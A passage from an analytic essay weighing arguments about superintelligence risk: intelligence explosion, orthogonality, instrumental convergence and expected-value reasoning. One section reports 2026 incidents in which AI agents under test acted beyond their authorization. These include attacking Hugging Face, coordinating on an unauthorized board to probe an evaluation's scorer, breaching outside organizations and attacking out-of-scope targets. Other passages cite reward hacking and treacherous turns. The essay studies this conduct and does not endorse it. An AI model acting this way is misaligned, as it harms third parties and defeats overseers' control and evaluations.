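AI might also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. During a spurt, *r* could look higher than 1 even though no explosion was coming.

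Other omissions make the model underestimate the potential for acceleration. Better AI earns money, which pays for chips, data and staff to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this second feedback loop in a fuller version of their model, where it can make progress accelerate even if software improvements alone would not. This loop would probably be slower than the software loop, since a company can copy a program in minutes but takes far longer to build a data centre.

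### One intelligence or many abilities

Some critics think the argument fails because intelligence is not a single quantity. Chalmers responds by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires an ability that helps systems create successors with more of that same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Gains in that ability must also come with gains in other important abilities, such as scientific reasoning.

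Thorstad agrees that vagueness about intelligence doesn't defeat the argument. In the Into AI Safety podcast interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he suggests replacing "intelligence" with a mixture of a hundred reasoning tests and benchmarks. If machines improved at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed humans on all of them, it would not be very reassuring to say that this wasn't really intelligence.

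The objection does raise a narrower problem, which is that a system could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at politics or biology. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make an intelligence explosion important, but he regards how far they would do so as an open question. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through economics. They think progress could accelerate in tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics, coding and AI research, without accelerating in the rest of the economy. This narrow acceleration would still matter for safety, because it could include finding flaws in other people's software, where results are also easy to check.

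### What recent measurements can show

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. It also found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected a modelling choice that had raised recent values by up to 20 percent, and other groups' later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, but progress since 2024 has still been faster than before.

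METR's measurements can't show whether that acceleration has continued. By May 2026 its time horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are not long enough. Models with horizons of a week and a month could therefore look the same on this test.

Epoch's index combines many benchmarks and has no such obvious ceiling. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. From then until September 2026, the pace was fairly steady, at about 14 to 16 points a year. If a point represents roughly the same amount of progress throughout the scale, a self-sustaining feedback loop should have made the yearly gains keep growing. One increase followed by a steady pace looks more like the effect of a new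 method or a surge of investment. But companies were adding staff and chips throughout this period, so the index can't show how much of the progress came from AI itself.

Evidence from inside the companies is more direct but harder to check. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post, it used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

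Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. If writing code takes a third of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous, the research goes only 1.5 times as fast. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement, which suggests that progress on benchmarks and in writing code had not carried over to the rest of researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the data outsiders need to settle the question, including how fast their software efficiency is growing, what they spend on each kind of research input, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

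### Danger without an explosion

Doubts about an explosion do not show that AI is safe. In the simple model, progress slows when *r* is 0.7, but quality still doubles three times in a little over four years. If AI were already close to human level, that eightfold improvement might let it outperform people at most things. Another commenter on *Summary* argues that the important threshold is the one where humans stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. On this view, the growth rate after that would matter much less.

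AI systems could also become powerful through numbers. If AI provided a thousand times as much intellectual labour as all human researchers, its owners or the systems themselves might gain enormous influence even if no single system was much cleverer than a person. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment don't depend on an intelligence explosion either.

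Thorstad welcomes such arguments, but thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to catch up and governments have time to react, so one system is less likely to dominate the world. It is also harder to explain how AI could destroy humanity without the extraordinary powers Bostrom described. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually cause it. This last point is weaker if those systems resemble current frontier models.

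In the interview, Thorstad also complains about people who defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, that AI will merely keep improving until it reaches AGI. He is right that this is a different claim and that evidence for it does not support the original hypothesis. But people who never relied on an intelligence explosion have no claim to retract, and the weaker hypothesis may be enough for some arguments for concern.

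## Whether a superintelligent system would have dangerous goals

A superintelligence would threaten people by its own choice only if its goals conflicted with theirs. Bostrom's early case for concern assumed that such a conflict could easily arise. He later defended this assumption with two theses, one about which goals an intelligent system could have and one about what it would do to achieve them.

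### Two theses and a missing claim

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants as means to something else. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so a highly intelligent system could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon make itself so.

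The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would help achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a system with a modest goal could use a lot of resources. For example, a system whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources forever to check that it had made 32, unless it had some reason to stop.

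In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) start the argument for danger from the premise that people could build an AI system too powerful to control. The argument also needs orthogonality, the claim that the system's goals might conflict with human values, because an uncontrollable system might still have good goals. It then needs convergence, the claim that even goals unrelated to people could lead the system to harm them. Otherwise, a system whose goal is to count sand might do so and leave everyone alone.

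The argument concludes only that people *could* build a system that threatens humanity. To show that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous, it needs a further claim about which goals training produces. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend only the claim that hostile AI is possible, then proceed as if they had shown it was likely.

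Bostrom's reason to expect bad goals was that a system with one simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. This was plausible in 2012, but it is less obvious now because developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains far more about what people value than about simple goals such as counting grains of sand.

### Whether greater intelligence would bring better goals

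Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy suggests that orthogonality is false. According to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), Kant held that more rational beings understand better what morality requires and are more strongly motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then behave better than people do. David Hume, by contrast, thought that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. On his view, a machine could know that it was causing suffering and have no reason to stop.

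Bostrom thinks that Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning and could, for instance, book all his painful dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom's claim about planning is therefore compatible with Kant's view of full rationality, and a system that plans well enough could be dangerous whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

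Experience might seem to favour Kant. In a summary of his work on the question, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses a more general argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a system that learned enough about the world would normally acquire moral abilities as well.

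The example of the scientists is weak evidence about machines, because scientists share most of their needs and feelings with other people. Railton's argument is better, but it is about abilities, and a system might have moral abilities without wanting to use them.

### The charge that "intelligence" has two meanings

Müller and Cannon think the danger argument fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater, to escape human control. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one already has. Each premise may be true in its own sense, but together they don't support a conclusion, any more than "rivers have banks" and "banks lend money" show that rivers have something that lends money.

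They then ask whether one sense could serve for both premises. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has superhuman instrumental intelligence but is harmless because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that the rest of the world affects its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They say people who worry about AI imagine a Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a system could have the first thought but not the second.

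Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could think both that it can't win if it is turned off and that other things matter more than winning. Only the first thought would affect its behaviour, because by the program's own standard nothing matters more than winning. Instrumental intelligence is therefore enough for both premises, and the distinction between the two thoughts is not arbitrary.

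This is a good answer to the charge of ambiguity, but it assumes that the system has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, making paperclips had never really been its final goal. He admits that this is slightly circular, since critics doubt that a superintelligence would have stable final goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also challenges the assumption, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

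People do seem to revise their deepest aims. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up after reflection. But hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. More convincingly, he also suggests that people and AI systems are very different, so orthogonality could be true of AI systems even if it is false of people. Müller and Cannon have therefore not shown that the danger argument is invalid, but they have shown how much it depends on the kind of goals an AI system would have.

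### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world, but argues that it might not care about their conclusions. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, so it is compatible with a very close link between intelligence and moral knowledge.

Moral knowledge would guarantee good conduct only if objective moral truths existed, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who discovered them would necessarily act on them. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate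 people. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

He also argues that internalism would be little comfort even if it were true. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. An internalist can agree that such a person might exist, but would deny that she sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong when she says that it is. Similarly, an internalist must accept that a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone by turning them into paperclips, and would deny only that it had made a genuine moral judgement.

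Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but treats it as a reason to lower the estimated risk. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10 percent, and who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the Tall Order is true and would save humanity, should lower their estimate to 7 percent. But even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not save humanity. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, such a system might replace people with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

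### What randomly drawn desires would favour

The convergence thesis combines two claims, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates in *Instrumental Divergence*. The first is that power is useful to have for almost any goal, and the second is that a rational system would seek it. The danger argument depends on the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first. In Gallow's example, being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

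Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He represents them by giving each way the world could turn out an independent random number, with higher numbers for outcomes Sia likes better. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected value. If Sia has *n* options and its chance of picking a particular one is above 1/*n*, rationality itself biases Sia towards that option.

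If a superintelligent system's desires are random and it faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, each act is equally likely to be the rational one, even if one of them involves seizing a power station. Gathering power would also be a mistake for some goals. If the system only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the milk.

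With more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia has three options. One has a certain outcome, while each of the others could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. The average of four random numbers is usually closer to the middle than a single number is, so the certain option is more often the best (and also more often the worst). If the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia chooses it about 40 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if there were no bias.
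- **Keeping its present desires**, as Bostrom predicted.
- **Having more choices later.** In the simplest case, turning left leads to one outcome and turning right lets Sia pick from three. The best of the four outcomes is on the right 75 percent of the time.

The table compares these findings with Bostrom's list. The exceptions are ones that Bostrom himself recognised.

| Means | Why it would usually help | When it might not | Does Gallow find a bias towards it? |
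|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working on its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead | No |
| Keeping present goals | The agent will still pursue them later | Others will cooperate only if it changes them | Yes |
| More intelligence | Better decisions | It can get reliable advice from experts | No |
| Better technology | More results from the same materials | Developing it costs more than it saves | No |
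| More resources | They can serve almost any purpose | Rivals have already taken them | No |

The bias towards having more choices is the closest to a bias towards power, since money and influence often keep options open. But a bid for power can fail in many ways, so it may conflict with the bias towards leaving less to chance. In an online discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in a case a commenter described. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

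Other philosophers have criticised attempts to make the convergence thesis precise. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading mathematical results about power-seeking face five challenges. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support the version of the thesis that implies danger.

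The main weakness of Gallow's result is his method of drawing desires. If the value Sia places on each world is drawn independently, Sia might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate an otherwise identical one with 1,001. Bostrom's paperclip maker, by contrast, always prefers more paperclips, so it can nearly always use more metal and energy. Gallow replied to critics that his method was the most natural one he could think of, and asked them for a better one. That is a fair request, but developers don't choose goals at random. They increasingly train AI agents to finish long and difficult projects, and money, time and access to other computers help with many of those. Gallow has shown that rationality alone gives little reason to expect power-seeking, but the goals that training produces could still give a much stronger one.

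### Which goals training might produce

Dung looks for evidence in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward that its developers specify. Developers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, including the score in a simple video game. Some systems have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Their high skill at something pointless is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

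Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could give a system the full range of a superintelligence's abilities. Rewarding a system only for moving in circles, for example, would give it no incentive to learn chemistry. Training a system to do many kinds of useful work might give it goals closer to human ones, or might only teach it to satisfy whoever scores the work.

In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015) disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem in AI research. Frontier models provide partial evidence for Davis's position. They can usually explain why a doctor shouldn't lie to a patient or why a promise matters, although nobody wrote out definitions of honesty or loyalty for them. But Dung was willing to grant that AI systems could explain morality. Getting a system to act on what it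 can explain may be harder, especially when a dishonest shortcut would earn a higher reward.

Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky attribute to AI in general a danger specific to systems designed to maximise a reward. Goertzel, who builds AI systems, prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of intelligence as "open-ended". On this account, an intelligent system organises itself and develops together with its surroundings, rather than maximising a single quantity. He also accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of showing that a terrible outcome is possible and then discussing it as if it were likely.

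Goertzel's complaint about likelihood is fair, because the orthogonality thesis alone can't show what training will produce. His point about design is less reassuring than it was in 2015, because developers now use reinforcement learning for most leading systems, including commercial chatbots. An open-ended system would not necessarily be safer. Goertzel describes such systems as developing in ways that people can only partly know, which would make their goals hard to check.

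### What real systems did in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that models under test had acted against outside systems without authorization. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published by OpenAI, concluded that the company's own agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared board. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

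This is some evidence for convergence on a small scale, because information about the scorer is useful for almost any task it marks. It is also good evidence that the agents pursued an aim OpenAI had not intended, and that OpenAI's containment was weak. It is poor evidence that the agents aimed to gain power, because an agent trying to understand a scorer has little use for a company's computers once the test is over.

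Anthropic's disclosure is harder to interpret. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. A model instructed to attack a practice target might have attacked a real one because it couldn't tell the difference. If so, the breaches would show that containment failed but little about the model's goals.

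The UK's AI Security Institute tested in a simulation whether AI models would carry out attacks they hadn't been asked to make. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off safeguards that would normally block some of this behaviour. The increase is worrying, but it doesn't show that Astra was more inclined to attack, because Sol may have tried as often and failed more.

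In September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI's pause in training that summer had evidently not solved the problem. But a model planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, hiding bad goals until it could resist correction, would have tried to pass the tests. The failure is therefore slight evidence that this model was not hiding bad goals in this way, though it is no evidence about models that passed.

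None of these incidents shows that a model had a stable long-term goal. Better evidence would be a model that pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks and over a long period, and gave up rewards to do so. A system with one fixed goal, such as the paperclip maker, should behave much more consistently than these models did. Astra's behaviour varied from run to run, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents did not join the attack on Hugging Face.

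But a system can do serious harm without such a goal. Müller and Cannon, who reject the argument for existential risk from superintelligence, still think that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly. A system would probably have to pursue one plan for a long time to take over the world, but it might shut down a hospital's computers after pursuing the wrong aim for only an afternoon.

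## How much weight a small chance of a vast loss should carry

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would probably have dangerous goals, but Bostrom thought in 2003 that "the enormity of the consequences" made even a small chance of its arriving soon worth serious consideration. That is hard to dispute as a reason to think about the subject, which takes few resources, but it is a more doubtful reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars or forbid a whole line of research.

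### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's claim relies on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. By this measure, a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people is as bad as the certain death of 80 million.

The long-term version also counts people who would never be born. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* starts from Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would kill 80 million more people than the first. Parfit thought the second war would be worse by far more than those extra deaths, because the survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation.

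Bostrom quantified this idea in 2013, in a passage that *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) later criticised. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom called this estimate conservative because it ignored space settlement and digital minds. If only the 8 billion people alive today counted, the same cut would be worth 80 lives, so almost all of the estimated value comes from future generations.

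### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom also wrote the best-known parody of this kind of arithmetic. In his 2009 article "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can deliver 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, more than the wallet is worth. The mugger can respond to further doubt by promising more days.

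Philosophers call this pattern fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any certain but moderate good. Wilkinson (2022) defines it more precisely in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Fanaticism is the claim that, for any sure benefit *v* and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite benefit *V* so large that a chance ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

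Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of letting infinitely many happy people exist in the far future. Expected value theory favours the research. Wilkinson admits that this seems intuitively wrong to him, but argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse.

One of his arguments, which he credits to the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead, proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still, and so on. If each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.999999, that chance falls to one in a million after about 14 million steps and can keep falling. If every gamble is better than the one before it, the last must be better than saving one life for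 certain.

To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to reject one of the steps, and so accept that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, can make up for a minute drop in the chance of saving them. Wilkinson concedes that some people will be willing to accept this, so he also examines what else their view implies. Many economists put a ceiling on value, so that each additional good life adds less than the one before. But then the merit of a gamble today could depend on how many good lives people led in ancient Egypt, since those lives already count toward the ceiling. An archaeologist's discovery could therefore change whether to fund AI safety, which seems absurd.

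### The case for ignoring very small probabilities

Other critics would ignore outcomes below some level of probability. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring small probabilities because people with limited time can't assign a precise probability to everything. He argues that any reasonable decision rule must therefore tolerate small errors, including treating a minute probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same argument would justify ignoring larger and larger probabilities. If people may ignore probabilities below ε because rules must allow some imprecision, the new rule must allow some imprecision too, so they may also ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them.

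Bradley Monton gives a different reason. Maximising expected value works well for someone who makes the same gamble many times, because the results average out, but a person lives only once and may never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and many people make such choices. This reply works for gambles that are independent and not too unlikely to succeed. If 8 billion people each took a separate one-in-a-billion chance of doing something wonderful, about eight would succeed. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, almost certainly none would. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but few governments would plan on that basis. Monton's point also has more force for superintelligence, because humanity can go extinct only once, so the results can't average out.

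A fixed cut-off also has a practical fault. If 10,000 researchers could each cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 10 million, together they would cut it by 0.1 percentage points, assuming their contributions added up. But if each ignored probabilities below one in a million, none would do the work. Anyone who wants a cut-off should therefore apply it to the effect of a whole policy, not to each person's share.

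Wilkinson doubts that intuition is a good guide to tiny probabilities, because people often misjudge even much larger ones. In one experiment, many participants considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason not to dismiss a 1 percent risk from AI. They are weaker evidence about the mugger, since someone who misjudges a surgical risk can still be right to refuse him.

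Pascal also has a reason to refuse even if he accepts fanaticism, which is a claim about what to do when the probabilities are known. He has no evidence that the chance of a reward is one in 10 quadrillion rather than a thousand times less, and there may be an equally small chance that the mugger rewards only people who refuse. Similarly, a donor who guesses that a project lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁶ can seldom rule out that it raises the risk by the same amount.

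### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad accepts expected value theory and the importance of creating happy lives for the sake of argument, but he thinks the calculations are still wrong. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity survives for 10 million centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Saving people from one danger is worth much less if another is likely to kill their descendants soon afterwards.

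A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *v* be the number of lives in each century that humanity survives, *f* the amount by which some measure cuts this century's risk, and *r* the risk in each later century. Without a limit on how long humanity could last, the measure adds an expected

*f* × *v* / *r*

lives. The table applies this to Bostrom's scenario, with a billion lives per century and a cut of 10⁻⁸. The last two rows also take account of his limit of a billion years.

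| Risk in each later century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| One in a million | About 10 million |
| None | 100 million |

The same measure is worth two million times as much in the last row as in the first. People who are pessimistic about every century therefore have less reason to think that reducing today's risk is enormously valuable. To keep Bostrom's result, they have to believe that risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis and doubts it. It could come true, for example, if a superintelligence removed other dangers, as Bostrom imagined in 2003.

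Thorstad applies similar corrections to a study of spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological threats by 1 percent. In one of the study's models, this cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk of extinction is 20 percent a century and the spending affects only the present century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad estimates that the best health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

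He also questions whether the future population will be so large. Birth rates are below replacement level in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Future generations would then outnumber the living by about three or four to one, rather than a million to one. Digital minds might multiply much faster, but it is also uncertain whether they would be conscious, or better off for existing.

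Thorstad's corrections are sound, but they don't remove the large numbers as completely as the table's first row suggests. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that risk will stay at 20 percent a century, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will disappear after this century. The measure is then worth about a million lives in expectation, nearly all of them from the unlikely case. Its expected value falls below 1,000 lives only if they think the chance that risk will disappear is less than about one in 100,000. So someone who agrees with Thorstad about future risk may still need a view on how much an unlikely but wonderful future should count.

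### A case that needs only the present generation

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, avoid these questions by using the methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI that kill at least 5 billion people. Together, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the three imply a risk of 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would be about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

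They then list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and AI safety research. They think these would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, that reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a low official value for each life and a steep discount for the ten-year wait, the benefit would be $646 billion.

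The calculation is simpler for a disaster that kills everyone. There are about 335 million Americans, so cutting the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points saves about 335,000 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a value of $14.2 million per life. This value reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a particular person's life. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay about $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Multiplying $14.2 million by 335,000 lives gives $4.76 trillion, or about $2.4 trillion if the benefit arrives in ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year.

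The calculation depends most on the assumption that the policy would reduce the risk by as much as claimed. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit present evidence, and claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it sounds modest. It also covers the whole package, of which AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion. Someone who thinks researchers don't yet know how to make a superintelligence safer could accept the pandemic measures and reject the AI ones.

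The value of a life is also less certain when the reduction in risk is this large. Surveys and wage data show what people pay to avoid small risks, often around one in 10,000. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is ten times as large, and at $14.2 million a life it implies that the average American, children included, would pay $14,200 for it. Many families couldn't afford that. But the $400 billion package costs about $1,200 per person over ten years, so it would still pass even if the official value were several times too high.

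Finally, any assessment of a measure has to include everything the measure gives up. A research grant gives up mostly money, whereas a pause would also delay any cures that superintelligence might bring.

### Why governments might stop there

Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on future generations because the argument "overshoots". If losing those generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, but a democratic government that tried this would soon lose office.

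They also think it would gain little, because the best measures for reducing existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures tend to achieve less. In their invented example, safer research would halve the chance of an engineered outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak ended in catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut a 1 percent risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

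This argument is persuasive when effective measures are cheap, as with disease monitoring, but it may be less persuasive for superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that only a worldwide ban would work, the effective measure is expensive, and safety grants that easily pass the test might achieve almost nothing. But if the risk is as high as they believe, a ban could pass an ordinary test too.

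### If extinction is bad only for the living

Some philosophers think that making existing people happier is good, but that creating new happy people is neutral. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive, and the people who would have been born later lose nothing by never existing. Parfit's second war is then worse than the first mainly because it kills 80 million more people.

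Public opinion on this depends on how researchers ask. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Many people evidently care about future generations once they think of them, but a government can't assume that voters would pay as much to protect those generations as they might be worth.

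Leaving out future people makes fanatical results less likely but not impossible. Wilkinson points out that one person's life could in theory be good without limit, so even someone who cares only about the living could face a mugger who promises immortality. This hardly matters at ordinary lifespans, because the loss is then 8 billion lives, which is vast but too small to make a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ worth any attention.

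### Consent to imposed risk

A person might object to the risk from superintelligence on grounds of consent, without adding up lives. Patients often accept dangerous surgery, but a surgeon may not operate on a healthy stranger without permission, even if the operation would probably do the stranger good. Similarly, a company that builds a superintelligence exposes billions of people to a danger they haven't accepted. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery omits the patient's consent.

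One difficulty with requiring consent is that people constantly impose risks on one another, as drivers do on pedestrians, without asking permission. But most people benefit from road transport, drivers follow rules that the public can change, and insurers can compensate many victims. Superintelligence might also benefit nearly everyone, but a handful of companies would decide how much danger to accept, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. Since 8 billion people can't each consent individually, the nearest substitute is political approval, which is roughly what the Statement on Superintelligence means by "strong public buy-in". Approval by American voters would still not amount to approval by people in Brazil or India.

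People who would die waiting for a cure haven't consented to delay either. Anyone who relies on consent must therefore hold that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. Many people believe this, and the law often treats the two differently, but a strict believer in expected value rejects the distinction.

An approach based on consent also treats small probabilities differently from one based on expected value. Under it, each person's complaint depends on the risk they face personally, and doesn't grow because 10¹⁶ others might exist later. A 5 percent chance of being killed by someone else's project is grounds for a serious complaint. A one in 100 million chance is far smaller than the risks people accept from traffic, so the complaint is small however many people share the risk.

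### Which probabilities make the dispute matter

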